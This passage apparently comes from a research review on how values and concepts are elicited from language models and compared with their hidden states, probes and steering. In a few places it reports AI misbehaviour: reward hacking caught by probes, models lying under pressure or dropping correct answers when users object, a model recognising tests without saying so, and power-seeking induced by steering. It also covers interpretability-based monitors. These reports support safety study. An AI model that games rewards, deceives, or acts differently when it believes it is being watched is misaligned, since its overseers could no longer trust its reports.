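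Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. With four answer options and no neutral one, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. With a neutral fifth option, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. The ranking could still be meaningful, because GPT-4o may have had slight leanings that affected its answers only when it had to choose, or its training may have taught it to call all lives equal whenever it could. But the ranking alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o had strong preferences or was only breaking ties.

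A Q-sort has the same weakness. Its middle column has room for only 28 of the 140 statements, so a sorter who considers them all equally important still has to put eight at the top. But the grid does remove differences in how respondents use a rating scale, because a model that strongly agrees with everything and one that mildly agrees have to use the same columns.

The wording of the instructions remains a problem. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1 and averaged three sorts per wording. The averages before and after paraphrasing correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0, and at 0.30 at a temperature of 0.7. Given how much GPT-5.1's sorts varied with the same prompt, the averages should correlate at about 0.73 if the wording makes no difference. So most of the change at a temperature of 0 came from the paraphrase.

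Some evidence is more favorable to forced choices. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), models judged how strongly texts expressed certain values. Paraphrasing the prompt changed their scores by an average of 3.6 points when they rated the texts and 2.3 points when they ranked them. However, this tested how models read other people's values. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) found much the same links between a persona's personality and how it handles emotions at work whether it used ratings or forced choices.

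Choices between two options can also be very orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies to the choices of seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of new choices. However, *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that several models preferred tradition to conformity 70% of the time, and conformity to stimulation 80% of the time. If a single scale explained these choices, the odds would multiply (7/3 × 4), and the models would prefer tradition to stimulation about 90% of the time, but they did so only 50% of the time.

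A model's orderly choices in one setting may not carry over to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Changing the task affected the models' choices much more than paraphrasing did. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. When comparing countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive.

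Forced sorting solves the problem of rating scales, but the results can still depend on wording, order and context. Researchers can reduce these effects by shuffling the statements and using several wordings. They can also add a second round in which the model may leave statements tied. If most of the ranking disappears in that round, it consisted largely of tie-breaks.

### Stated values and conduct

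A model could rank its values the same way in every format and still choose actions that don't match that ranking. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they chose in different countries and situations, and found substantial gaps.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a value questionnaire and then a series of dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions that represented different values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both correlations are weak. They are also very uncertain because each has only ten data points, one per value. With so few, an ordinary 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

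The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, including pairs of American and Chinese models. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kan, He and colleagues (2026). *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* found that Western models prioritized autonomy and Chinese models prioritized harmony. The models may have agreed here because the Reddit dilemmas asked for practical advice. If the action that represents power is usually bad advice, every competent model will avoid it, whatever its values.

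Huang and colleagues also report that rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3% but the choices by only 2.5%. Some of this difference arises because random changes cancel out much more across the 15,000 dilemma questions, which contain about 6,000 actions per value, than across the questionnaire, which has about four items per value.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same 5,144 situations for three tasks, so the content did not differ between them. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own answers. The study tested 35 configurations, each a model with particular settings, but only 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In 10 of these, ratings reliably predicted choices. Across all 17, the typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the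 time, counting ties as half.

The ranking of values from ratings agreed less closely with the ranking from written answers (median correlation 0.43) than with the ranking from choices (0.73). In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight comparisons, and then wrote an answer about legal options and safety. Some of the difference in correlation may be measurement error, because programs identified the values in the written answers and often disagreed with one another.

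All of these tasks measure what models say they would do or recommend. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated preferences with play in three games where players' interests conflict. In the elicitation tasks, models without a persona seemed to care more about others and the environment, but in the games they favored their own payoff more than their stated preferences predicted. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave on everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched what they did.

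Even a good match wouldn't show that a model was describing itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things like lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well, at 0.28. The average behavior of the other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53. Models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

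The same check would be useful for values, because models have such similar priorities. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose, and their preferences were similar. Even if a model's value sort predicts its conduct, another model's sort might predict it equally well. For the furniture shop, a researcher could count how often several models each break a promise to a customer or lie about it, and check whether a model's own ranking of honesty and loyalty predicts its counts better than the other models' rankings do.

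## How elicitation compares with embeddings, probes and hidden states

All the techniques so far start from a model's answers. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can also read the numbers it computes while producing an answer and compare them with a map based on its sorts or choices. Nobody can do this with human informants, so researchers have an unusual chance to test elicitation itself when they study models.

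### Fixed vectors and hidden states

A static embedding, such as FastText or word2vec, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Because these embeddings come from separate programs, a researcher can use them without access to the model under study, but they can't show anything specific to that model. They also give both meanings of "bat" the same position, somewhere between the animals and the sports equipment.

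A word's hidden state depends on its context, so "bat" has a different hidden state in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball. To compare two words, a researcher runs the model on text containing each word, reads their hidden states at the same layer and usually calculates the cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two vectors, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

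Raw cosine similarities can be misleading because a model's hidden states tend to share a large common component. Suppose the hidden states are (10, 2, 1) for trout, (10, 1, 2) for salmon and (10, −3, −3) for lamp. Trout then has a similarity of 0.99 with salmon and 0.82 with lamp, so trout and lamp appear similar. Subtracting the average of the three vectors, (10, 0, 0), removes this component and changes the similarities to 0.80 and −0.95.

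The text around the word also matters. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B some solved examples, followed by a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. They measured the similarities among concepts in the hidden states and correlated them with those from a prompt with 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. The structure was therefore quite stable, although every prompt had the same dictionary format.

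These similarities also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices for the objects in THINGS, compared with 43.5% for FastText and a human ceiling of about 67%. A model's hidden states therefore contain more of the structure in people's choices than fixed word vectors like FastText's do, even though people judged photographs and the model read descriptions.

Representational similarity analysis compares hidden states with pile sorts by making a similarity matrix from each and correlating the scores for matching pairs of items. The matrices are needed because a hidden state may be a list of 4,096 numbers, while a pile sort contains no numbers to compare them with. The earlier comparison of the triad and pile matrices for four fish used the same method and gave a correlation of 0.54.

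### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe tests whether hidden states contain a particular piece of information. For example, a researcher labels some fish as freshwater or saltwater, and a program looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state that separates the two groups. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to get a reward.

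A probe's good fit means little unless the probe is also tested on new items. With thousands of numbers per hidden state and only 19 fish, a probe can almost always separate any two groups, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A probe that works on new fish shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it sorts fish.

A probe can also only find properties that the researcher has named. If a model groups fish partly by how people cook them, a probe for freshwater and saltwater won't show this. A free list might show it by including "frying fish" as a kind of fish.

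A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers name the features after training, just as they name the dimensions of a sparse embedding after fitting it to triad choices. But the autoencoder finds its patterns in hidden states rather than in answers.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a famous image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread such examples and that people can understand most neurons directly. If that is right, the autoencoder may be unnecessary, and its features may reflect the autoencoder itself as much as the model it was trained on.

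Steering changes the hidden states instead of only reading them. A researcher takes a direction, such as the average hidden state for sea animals minus the average for other animals, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model writes. If the model then names more sea animals than it does after a random change of the same size, the direction has influenced the answer.

| Method | Access it needs | Where the categories come from | What it measures | Can it show cause? |
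|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free lists | Text answers | The model | Which items the model names, and when | Only the effect of the prompt |
| Sorts and triads | Text answers | The researcher or a free list chooses the items; the answers supply the groups | Which items the model treats as alike in the task | Only the effect of the prompt |
| Static embeddings | None | Patterns in text | Which words people use in similar contexts | No |
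| Hidden-state similarity | The model's files | The researcher chooses the words, prompt and layer | Which words have similar hidden states | No |
| Linear probes | The model's files and labeled examples | The researcher | Whether a named property is readable | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | The model's files and a lot of text | Features fitted without labels and named afterwards | Which patterns recur in hidden states | Only with steering |
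| Steering | The ability to change hidden states | Whoever chose the direction | How the output changes | Yes, for that direction |

Elicitation needs the least access to the model, and free listing leaves the most room for the model's own categories. But the resulting map may not resemble anything inside the model.

### Eight models and 17.5 million trials

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with their hidden states. The study used 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. The models completed more than 17.5 million trials across two tasks.

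In the forced-choice task, the researchers gave the model a cue word, such as "dog", and 16 other nouns, and the model chose the two most related to the cue. For each cue, they shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 sets, so each noun appeared with the cue exactly once. In the free association task, the model wrote five words for each cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. Both tasks produced roughly 600 usable answers per cue, so neither had much more data than the other.

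Schiekiera and colleagues counted two cues as similar if the model gave the same answers to both. They gave less weight to words that the model gave in answer to almost every cue. They correlated these similarities with the hidden-state similarities for 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table shows the averages over all eight models, all layers after the initial one and four ways of prompting for the hidden states.

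| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.11 |

Forced choice did far better than free association, and the researchers attribute this to how the answers overlap. Suppose that in free association a model answers "dog" with "leash", "bark" and "puppy", and "wolf" with "pack", "howl" and "moon". The two lists share no words, so the similarity is 0, the same as for "dog" and "stapler". In forced choice, every cue has the same pool of possible answers, so the model can choose "fox", "animal" and "hunter" for both "dog" and "wolf".

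Forced choice also gives information about weakly related words. About 85% of the random sets of 16 contain none of a cue's 50 closest nouns, so the model usually has to choose among weak relations, as in De Deyne's remote triads. Free association rarely produces such pairs, although most noun pairs are of this kind.

This helps explain why free association did much better on a different measure. On average, a word's five nearest neighbors in the hidden states had an 18% overlap with its five nearest in free association, and a 20% overlap with its five nearest in forced choice. With 200 neighbors, the overlap for forced choice rose to 29%, while the overlap for free association was highest at five. Free association is therefore almost as good as forced choice for finding a word's closest neighbors, but much worse for mapping a whole vocabulary.

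The gap between the two tasks also depended on the type of word. It was about 0.13 for plants, animals and food, and about 0.30 for nouns about thinking, attributes and feelings. A constrained task is therefore more useful for studying virtues or emotions than for studying fruit.

Hidden states also carry information that isn't about relatedness, such as spelling and grammar, so the correlation of 0.43 shouldn't be read as a score out of 1. The correlation also depends on how researchers obtain the hidden states. Averaging each noun's hidden state over 50 ordinary sentences gave 0.35, while using the task instructions gave 0.46. The best match was about 30% of the way through the layers with prompts that focused on the word, but about 72% of the way through with the ordinary sentences. Comparing a pile sort with only one layer and one prompt could easily give an unrepresentative result.

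### How much is specific to one model?

A model's hidden states matched other models' hidden states much better than they matched its own answers. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choice, using only text, reached 58% of the correlation that the other models' hidden states did (0.43 versus 0.74). But forced choice explained only about a third as much of the variance (the squared correlation), at about 18% versus 55%.

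The researchers also tested whether a model's answers helped predict its hidden-state similarity when data from other models was already included. They fit a regression on 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs of the remaining 1,000. With FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states as predictors, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the model's own forced choices and free associations raised this to 58.7%.

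If forced choice had been unrelated to the other predictors, its correlation of 0.43 would have added about 0.18 to the proportion of variance explained. The two tasks together added only 0.018, or about 4% of the variance the other predictors left unexplained. So most of what the answers showed about a model's hidden states was also true of the other seven models.

Some gains were larger than the average. For Gemma 2 9B, adding the behavioral data raised explained variance by 0.159 when the hidden states came from ordinary sentences. The regression may also understate the value of forced choice, because it used unweighted counts to keep information about the test nouns out of the training data. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using elicitation to find one model's peculiarities.

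This result is more encouraging for a researcher who wants to know how language models in general organize common nouns, because that researcher is looking for shared structure. Constrained choices recover some of that structure without access to any model files, but they require almost 1.6 million forced-choice trials per model. Averaging the hidden states of these eight models might predict how a ninth, similar model represents the nouns better than questioning the ninth would. A much larger closed model might have less in common with the eight.

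A more direct test of specificity would check whether Llama's choices match Llama's hidden states better than Gemma's choices do. If they don't, elicitation has found nothing specific to Llama. Blandfort and Pawar applied the same check to models' predictions of their own behavior.

Schiekiera and colleagues didn't test triads, but list them among the tasks for future work. Triads share the main advantage of forced choice, since every answer comes from a fixed set of items, but each answer contains much less information. Choosing two of 16 words ranks each of the two above 14 others, which makes 28 comparisons, while an anchored triad makes one. But a domain of 20 virtues needs far fewer comparisons than 5,000 nouns. Triads would probably also match hidden states better than free association does, though the 0.43 figure can't be assumed to hold for triads or pile sorts.

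Forced choice also has a drawback that the correlations don't reflect. The researchers chose all 5,000 nouns, so no model could introduce a word they had left out. Free association may be useful for finding which words to include, even if it is a poor basis for the map itself.

### Inside an animal list

The comparison above concerns finished answers, whereas *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, September 2026) follows the hidden states while a model is writing a list. Leckie, Todd and Foster asked five models with 2 to 9 billion weights to name as many animals as they could. Studies of the lists alone had disagreed about the foraging pattern, so they looked for signs of it inside the models.

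Their main tool was the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A lens, as *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines it, is anything that turns a model's internal activity into something a person can partly interpret, usually a ranking of tokens.

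A Jacobian is a table of how much small changes to the numbers at one layer change the numbers at another. If raising one number at layer 10 by 0.01 raises a number at the last layer by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Multiplying a middle layer's hidden state by the average table estimates the hidden state's effect on the last layer, which the researcher can convert into scores for words. For example, the lens may give "sea" a high score while a model is writing "dolphin".

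The average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the texts degrade the average, and they improved the lens by grouping similar hidden states and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. Leckie and colleagues used ready-made lenses of the original kind, which were available for four of their five models.

They defined a switch as an animal that shared no category with the one before it, using a standard set of categories such as pets, African animals and water animals. Before each new animal, they counted how many of the 25 words with the highest lens scores were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch. For example, if a model has just listed "shark, whale, dolphin" and "squid" is the only unnamed water animal in the top 25, a switch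 to "dog" becomes more likely.

In three of the four models, all except Qwen, the count from the lens predicted switching better than the number of unnamed animals left in the whole category did. Every list uses up its categories, so running out of animals in general would be a simpler explanation for switching, but it is less well supported in those three models.

Words for categories also became more active before a switch. The score for "water" rose as a model approached its first water animal, although "water" never appeared in the list. Scores for unrelated categories rose less, then fell at the switch. Leckie and colleagues suggest that categories compete and the winning category determines which animals the model lists next.

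To test whether these patterns influence the list, the researchers steered the models toward particular categories. Adding the average direction for a category's animals made Gemma 2 9B name an animal from that category next in up to 68% of attempts, but this worked best at layer 40 of 42. Adding the direction for sea animals so close to the output is not very different from directly raising the probability of the word "shark". Steering with a category word like "water" is more informative because it tended to work best in the middle and later-middle layers. It succeeded in up to 45% of attempts in Gemma.

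Leckie and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents switching itself, regardless of the new category. They trained a probe to predict switches and tested it on categories it had not seen. The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random switch above a random non-switch, so guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUC was 0.72 just before the next animal and 0.87 at the animal itself. The 0.72 is more interesting because, once "dog" has followed "shark", the hidden state can simply reflect the contrast between them.

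Steering along the earlier direction raised Gemma's switching rate from 29% to 70%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 7%. Random changes of the same size had significantly weaker effects at the best layers. But steering also damaged the lists. In the published example of a list steered away from switching, the first 21 entries include "cow" and "goat" four times each. Some of the fall to 7% may therefore reflect the model repeating animals rather than exploring a category more thoroughly.

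Even so, the study supports the assumption behind free listing that runs of related animals aren't only a feature of the finished text. The activity of unnamed animals and categories helps predict what comes next and influences it. The study also confirms the problem with Smith's index, since an animal's place in the list depends partly on which category was active. To help separate this effect from the animal's salience, a researcher could use the lens to rank animals by how active they are before the model names the first one, then compare this ranking with *S*.

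All five models are small by current standards, and the categories came from research on people. If a model groups animals differently, the analysis will count category switches where the model stayed within one of its own categories.

### Schwartz's circle without respondents

Researchers have also looked for Schwartz's circle of values outside models' answers. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* used only the text of the 57 questionnaire items, with no answers from people or models. An embedding model turned each item, such as one about wanting to have a good time, into a vector.

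The researchers treated each position in the vectors as a respondent, and the number in that position as that respondent's rating of the item. They then subtracted the average vector of all 57 items from each item's vector, the same correction that researchers make to people's ratings. The circle needs negative similarities, and without this correction there were almost none, because all the items are short sentences about what matters to someone.

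After the correction, the similarities between the 19 narrower values correlated at 0.74 with those from people in 49 countries, explaining 55% of their variance. Multidimensional scaling placed the values in a rough circle. After the researchers rotated it to match the human map, its two coordinates had similarity scores of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human coordinates, where 1 is a perfect match.

The figures come from the best of five embedding models. Subtracting an average always makes some similarities negative, but it doesn't determine which ones, so the match with people is still informative. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire is available online and that the models may have seen it in training. They consider this a minor problem because they never told the models what structure they were looking for. A new set of items for the same values would be a stronger test.

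*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found the similar arrangement in hidden states using 26,334 real user requests relevant to Schwartz's values. Models responded to the requests once normally and once with an instruction to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then judged which responses expressed the value. The direction for benevolence, for example, is the average hidden state over responses that express benevolence minus the average over responses that don't.

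This gave two directions for each value, one from normal responses and one from prompted ones. The researchers split each pair into a shared axis, for what the two have in common, and a difference axis. In Qwen2.5 7B, the ten shared axes formed groups that fit Schwartz's theory, and two principal components captured 72.5% of the variation among them. For ten unrelated directions in a space that large, the figure would be only about 22%. The difference axes didn't form Schwartz's circle, so not every set of ten directions produces this result.

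The match with the theoretical circle is less certain. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the researchers report an *R*² of about 0.6 to 0.7. If they fitted one point per group, this is weak evidence, because four random points would give an *R*² of 0.5 on average. More convincingly, the match for all ten values was significantly better than random.

This study could also test whether the directions influence behavior, which a pile sort of value words cannot do. Adding a direction to Qwen's hidden states raised its questionnaire score for the corresponding value by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale when the direction came from normal responses, and 2.44 when it came from prompted responses. These figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers had used the same questionnaire to choose the best layer. When the model answered in its own words, the gains were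 about 1.0 and 1.1 on a ten-point scale.

Steering along the directions also had effects outside questionnaires, which is better evidence of a link to behavior than any arrangement of ten points. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and rule violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both.

The circle itself adds less evidence about the model's values. A direction is an average over whole responses, so two values will have similar directions if the model writes about them in similar words. The embedding study shows that wording alone can produce the circle, so finding it in a model's sorts, hidden states and questionnaire answers doesn't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

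### Turning hidden states into text

In both value studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Several newer tools describe hidden states without a list of categories, so they are closer to free listing. The Jacobian lens is one of them, but each of its patterns corresponds to a particular word, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, so a category without a short name, such as fish that people catch and release, would be harder to find.

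Natural language autoencoders can write longer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn a hidden state into text and another to turn the text back into a hidden state. The reward increases as the second hidden state gets closer to the original. The training doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a description could help with the reconstruction and still contain false details. The researchers therefore checked important findings with other methods.

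Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the researchers found cases in which its hidden states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. A model that treats a questionnaire or Q-sort as a test might answer questions or rank statements differently than it otherwise would, and its responses alone wouldn't reveal this.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained models to write example texts instead of descriptions. Given a direction, such a model writes text that should produce hidden states pointing the same way. Anyone with the original model's files can check this by running that model on the text, which is a stricter check than reading a plausible description. The examples activated 89% of sparse autoencoder features that were not part of the training. A person still has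 to work out what the examples have in common.

The two largest groups working on such methods have changed their goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and fellow members of Google DeepMind's team, described a shift from fully reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

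Lindsey also expects that reading only a model's answers and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Elicitation relies on answers too, but the model doesn't have to explain them, since a hundred triad choices can reveal a pattern it never describes. The greater risk is that the choices come from a process the researcher didn't intend, such as recognizing a well-known questionnaire, and that the written reasoning no longer shows this.

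With an open model, researchers can combine the new tools with elicitation. Suppose a model puts honesty, loyalty and punctuality in one pile and labels it "reliability". A researcher could average the hidden states for these three words, subtract the average for all the virtues in the sort, and use a method like Feng's to generate text that activates the resulting direction. Sentences about kept promises and returned loans would support the label, while sentences like those in job references would suggest that the pile contains traits employers praise.

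## Whether patterned answers show concepts that the model has

A model that puts honesty, loyalty and punctuality in one pile may have a concept of reliability that it uses in many situations. It may also have repeated a grouping from a management textbook, or made the pile only because the prompt asked for piles. The inference from the pile to the concept needs four premises:

1. The answers are stable, so harmless changes to the question don't alter the pattern.
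2. Different tasks produce the same structure.
3. The structure is the model's own and not a retelling of what people have written.
4. The same structure shapes what the model does when nobody asks it to sort or compare anything.

Having a concept in this sense means treating some things alike and others differently across many situations, and doesn't require consciousness. A model can satisfy only some of the premises. For example, a model that recites a textbook grouping may give stable answers without the grouping affecting its advice.

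### God's truth or hocus-pocus

Anthropologists had much the same argument about people's words for relatives. In 1960, Wallace and Atkins acknowledged that theirs was not the only analysis that fitted English kin terms. They thought anthropologists should prefer the one closest to "psychological reality", the distinctions that speakers use, but they had no method for identifying which one that was. According to Boster, Goodenough solved the problem to his own satisfaction by serving as his own informant and rejecting any analysis that felt wrong.

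Suppose an analyst has eight words, such as the Hanunóo pronouns, and wants three yes-or-no features that give each word a different combination. There are 8!, or 40,320, ways to assign the words to the combinations. Reordering the features or swapping "yes" and "no" within a feature doesn't change the analysis. Each analysis is therefore counted 48 times, and dividing by 48 leaves 840 different analyses. Most of them are silly, but the list of words alone isn't enough to rule them out.

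Burling (1964) made this the main argument of *Cognition and Componential Analysis: God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?* According to the summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, Burling also doubted that everyday categories have clear boundaries. A cedar has neither proper needles nor ordinary leaves, so it's unclear whether speakers count it as an evergreen. One analysis Burling criticized was Frake's partial account of disease terms in Subanun, a language of the Philippines. Hundreds of other analyses might have been equally good. Burling leaned towards "hocus-pocus" and recommended that anthropologists settle for rules describing how people apply words to things. Frake and Dell Hymes replied in the same journal, and Burling answered them.

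In work published the same year, Romney and D'Andrade responded to the problem by using several tasks with kin terms to collect more kinds of evidence. Multidimensional scaling of the answers to their triad test produced a map whose three dimensions corresponded to the three features in their own analysis.

The dispute continued for decades. Sanday, in *The "Psychological Reality" of American-English Kinship Terms*, used two further tasks to infer how people store kin terms in memory, then compared the result with the componential model. Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, was still answering the objections that too many analyses fit the data and that anthropologists describe other people's categories in their own English. Wierzbicka responded by defining kin terms using only meanings that every language has a word for.

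Both objections apply to models. Many internal structures could produce the same pile of virtues, and "reliability" may be the researcher's word for whatever the virtues in the pile have in common. A triad test can help choose between two explanations if they predict different answers. But Romney and D'Andrade's result reversed when "my" came before each term, so even a successful prediction may hold only for one way of thinking about the items.

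### Stability is not enough

Models' answers about values can change with the wording or the order of the options, but some of their patterns are very stable. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) studied how eight models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna, distinguish emotions. The researchers wrote 270 scenarios about 15 emotions. The models and 72 people in the US imagined themselves in each scenario and answered 17 questions about it, such as how pleasant the situation was. Using the 17 ratings as coordinates for each scenario, the researchers could measure the distances between emotions and the variation within each one.

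All eight models placed different emotions further apart than people did, and scenarios about the same emotion closer together. Telling the models to answer as someone of a particular nationality left this structure almost unchanged. Describing the scenarios in the third person increased the separation, and removing the emotion's name reduced it somewhat. Giving the models a description of a personality, such as a neurotic one, had a larger effect. But the personalities that reduced the separation most also moved the ratings further from those of people in general.

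This is good evidence of stability, at least for emotions. But a model could produce stable answers with a crude rule, such as giving every fear scenario nearly the same ratings because the prompt contains the word "fear". In a test that left out the emotion's name, the models identified the intended emotion only 53% of the time, but even when they identified it correctly, their ratings remained more sharply separated than people's.

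### Three tasks and thirty concepts

The best-known evidence that models lack a single structure across tasks comes from Suresh and colleagues. They gave people three tasks about 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians, and gave GPT-3 the same tasks with some adjustments. The items divide broadly into living and nonliving things, and more finely within each group.

For the feature task, GPT-3 listed features of each concept, producing 580 different features. The researchers then asked it whether each concept had each feature, including odd combinations such as an alligator having wheels. GPT-3's original lists contained 786 of the 17,400 combinations, but it answered yes to 7,845. For the triad task, GPT-3 answered the same 3,600 anchored questions as people did. For the rating task, it rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of concepts from 1 to 7.

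The table shows the squared Procrustes correlations, or shares of variance, between the resulting maps, with the human figures for comparison:

| | People's features | People's triads | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People's features** | – | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| **People's triads** | 0.96 | – | 0.72 |
| **GPT-3's features** | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| **GPT-3's triads** | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| **GPT-3's ratings** | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

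GPT-3's answers on the feature and triad tasks matched the human maps fairly well, but its similarity ratings didn't. The ratings also captured less than half the variance in GPT-3's feature and triad answers, whereas those two sets of answers shared 72% of their variance with each other.

Suresh and colleagues explain the contrast with the idea of a conceptual core. According to some theories of human memory, people use one store of knowledge about crocodiles to name, sort and compare them, and the task has very little effect on that store. A language model's hidden states depend on context, so it may have no meaning for "crocodile" that stays the same across questions, and each task may produce a different structure. When the researchers had some models reason step by step, their maps became more like people's, but only some of these models became more consistent across tasks, and none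 was nearly as consistent as people.

### One weak task and one easy distinction

Much of this argument depends on the ratings. The 72% shared by GPT-3's features and triads is less than the 96% shared by people's, but the same as the 72% shared by people's triads and ratings. Without the rating task, GPT-3 would look somewhat less coherent than people, but not incoherent.

The rating task was also harder for GPT-3 because the human map used averages of ten people's ratings, which can distinguish finer degrees of similarity than single ratings. GPT-3 apparently rated each pair once, so it had only seven possible scores for 435 pairs, and many pairs must have tied. A fairer comparison would use one person's ratings or average GPT-3's ratings over several wordings of the question.

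The other two tasks may have been too easy. In 52% of the possible anchored triads from these 30 concepts, exactly one of the two options belongs to the same broad group as the reference. If an informant only distinguished tools from reptiles and amphibians, and guessed whenever this didn't settle the answer, someone who knew only that distinction could predict the informant's choices 76% of the time (52% plus half of the remaining 48%). The maps predicted 75% of people's new choices and 78% of GPT-3's. Many triads also had no sensible answer, such as whether a caiman or a crocodile is more like a shovel. The triads therefore provide little evidence of any structure within the two groups.

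The high correlations between maps may come from the same distinction. If the gap between the two groups accounts for 85% of the variance in each of two maps, their squared Procrustes correlation will be about 0.72 (0.85²) or a little higher, even if the maps have nothing else in common. People's three maps may agree on much more than this gap, but the correlations don't show how much.

GPT-3's triad answers did separate the two groups, so its poor ratings probably don't mean that it couldn't tell a snake from a hammer. It may have used the scale badly. Suresh and colleagues could reply that this supports their argument, because a person who knows the difference can also express it on a scale from 1 to 7. That's a reasonable point, but it shows only that GPT-3 had difficulty applying what it knew in one format, not that it had no stable concepts.

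The blog post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* raises another limitation of the study, which is that all 30 concepts are physical things. The post argues that seeing and handling things gives people a conceptual core that a model trained on text can't have. If so, people should be less consistent about abstract concepts, which they can't see or handle. Suresh and colleagues also mention the models' lack of sensory experience, and accept that a larger set of concepts might produce a different result.

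### Newer models, other tasks

The original finding is still cited as a general fact about language models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), for instance, describes it as a fundamental difference between models and people. But the study of emotions found the opposite pattern in newer models. Besides rating scenarios, participants and models ranked the 17 questions by how well they distinguish two emotions, such as guilt and anger. The researchers then checked whether the top-ranked questions were the ones that separated the two emotions in the scenario ratings.

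For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average correlation between the two was 0.55, the highest of the eight models. For people it was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People may not know which aspects of a situation distinguish their own guilt from their anger, or those aspects may differ from person to person. A second method gave similar results, with correlations of up to 0.43 for models and 0.04 for people.

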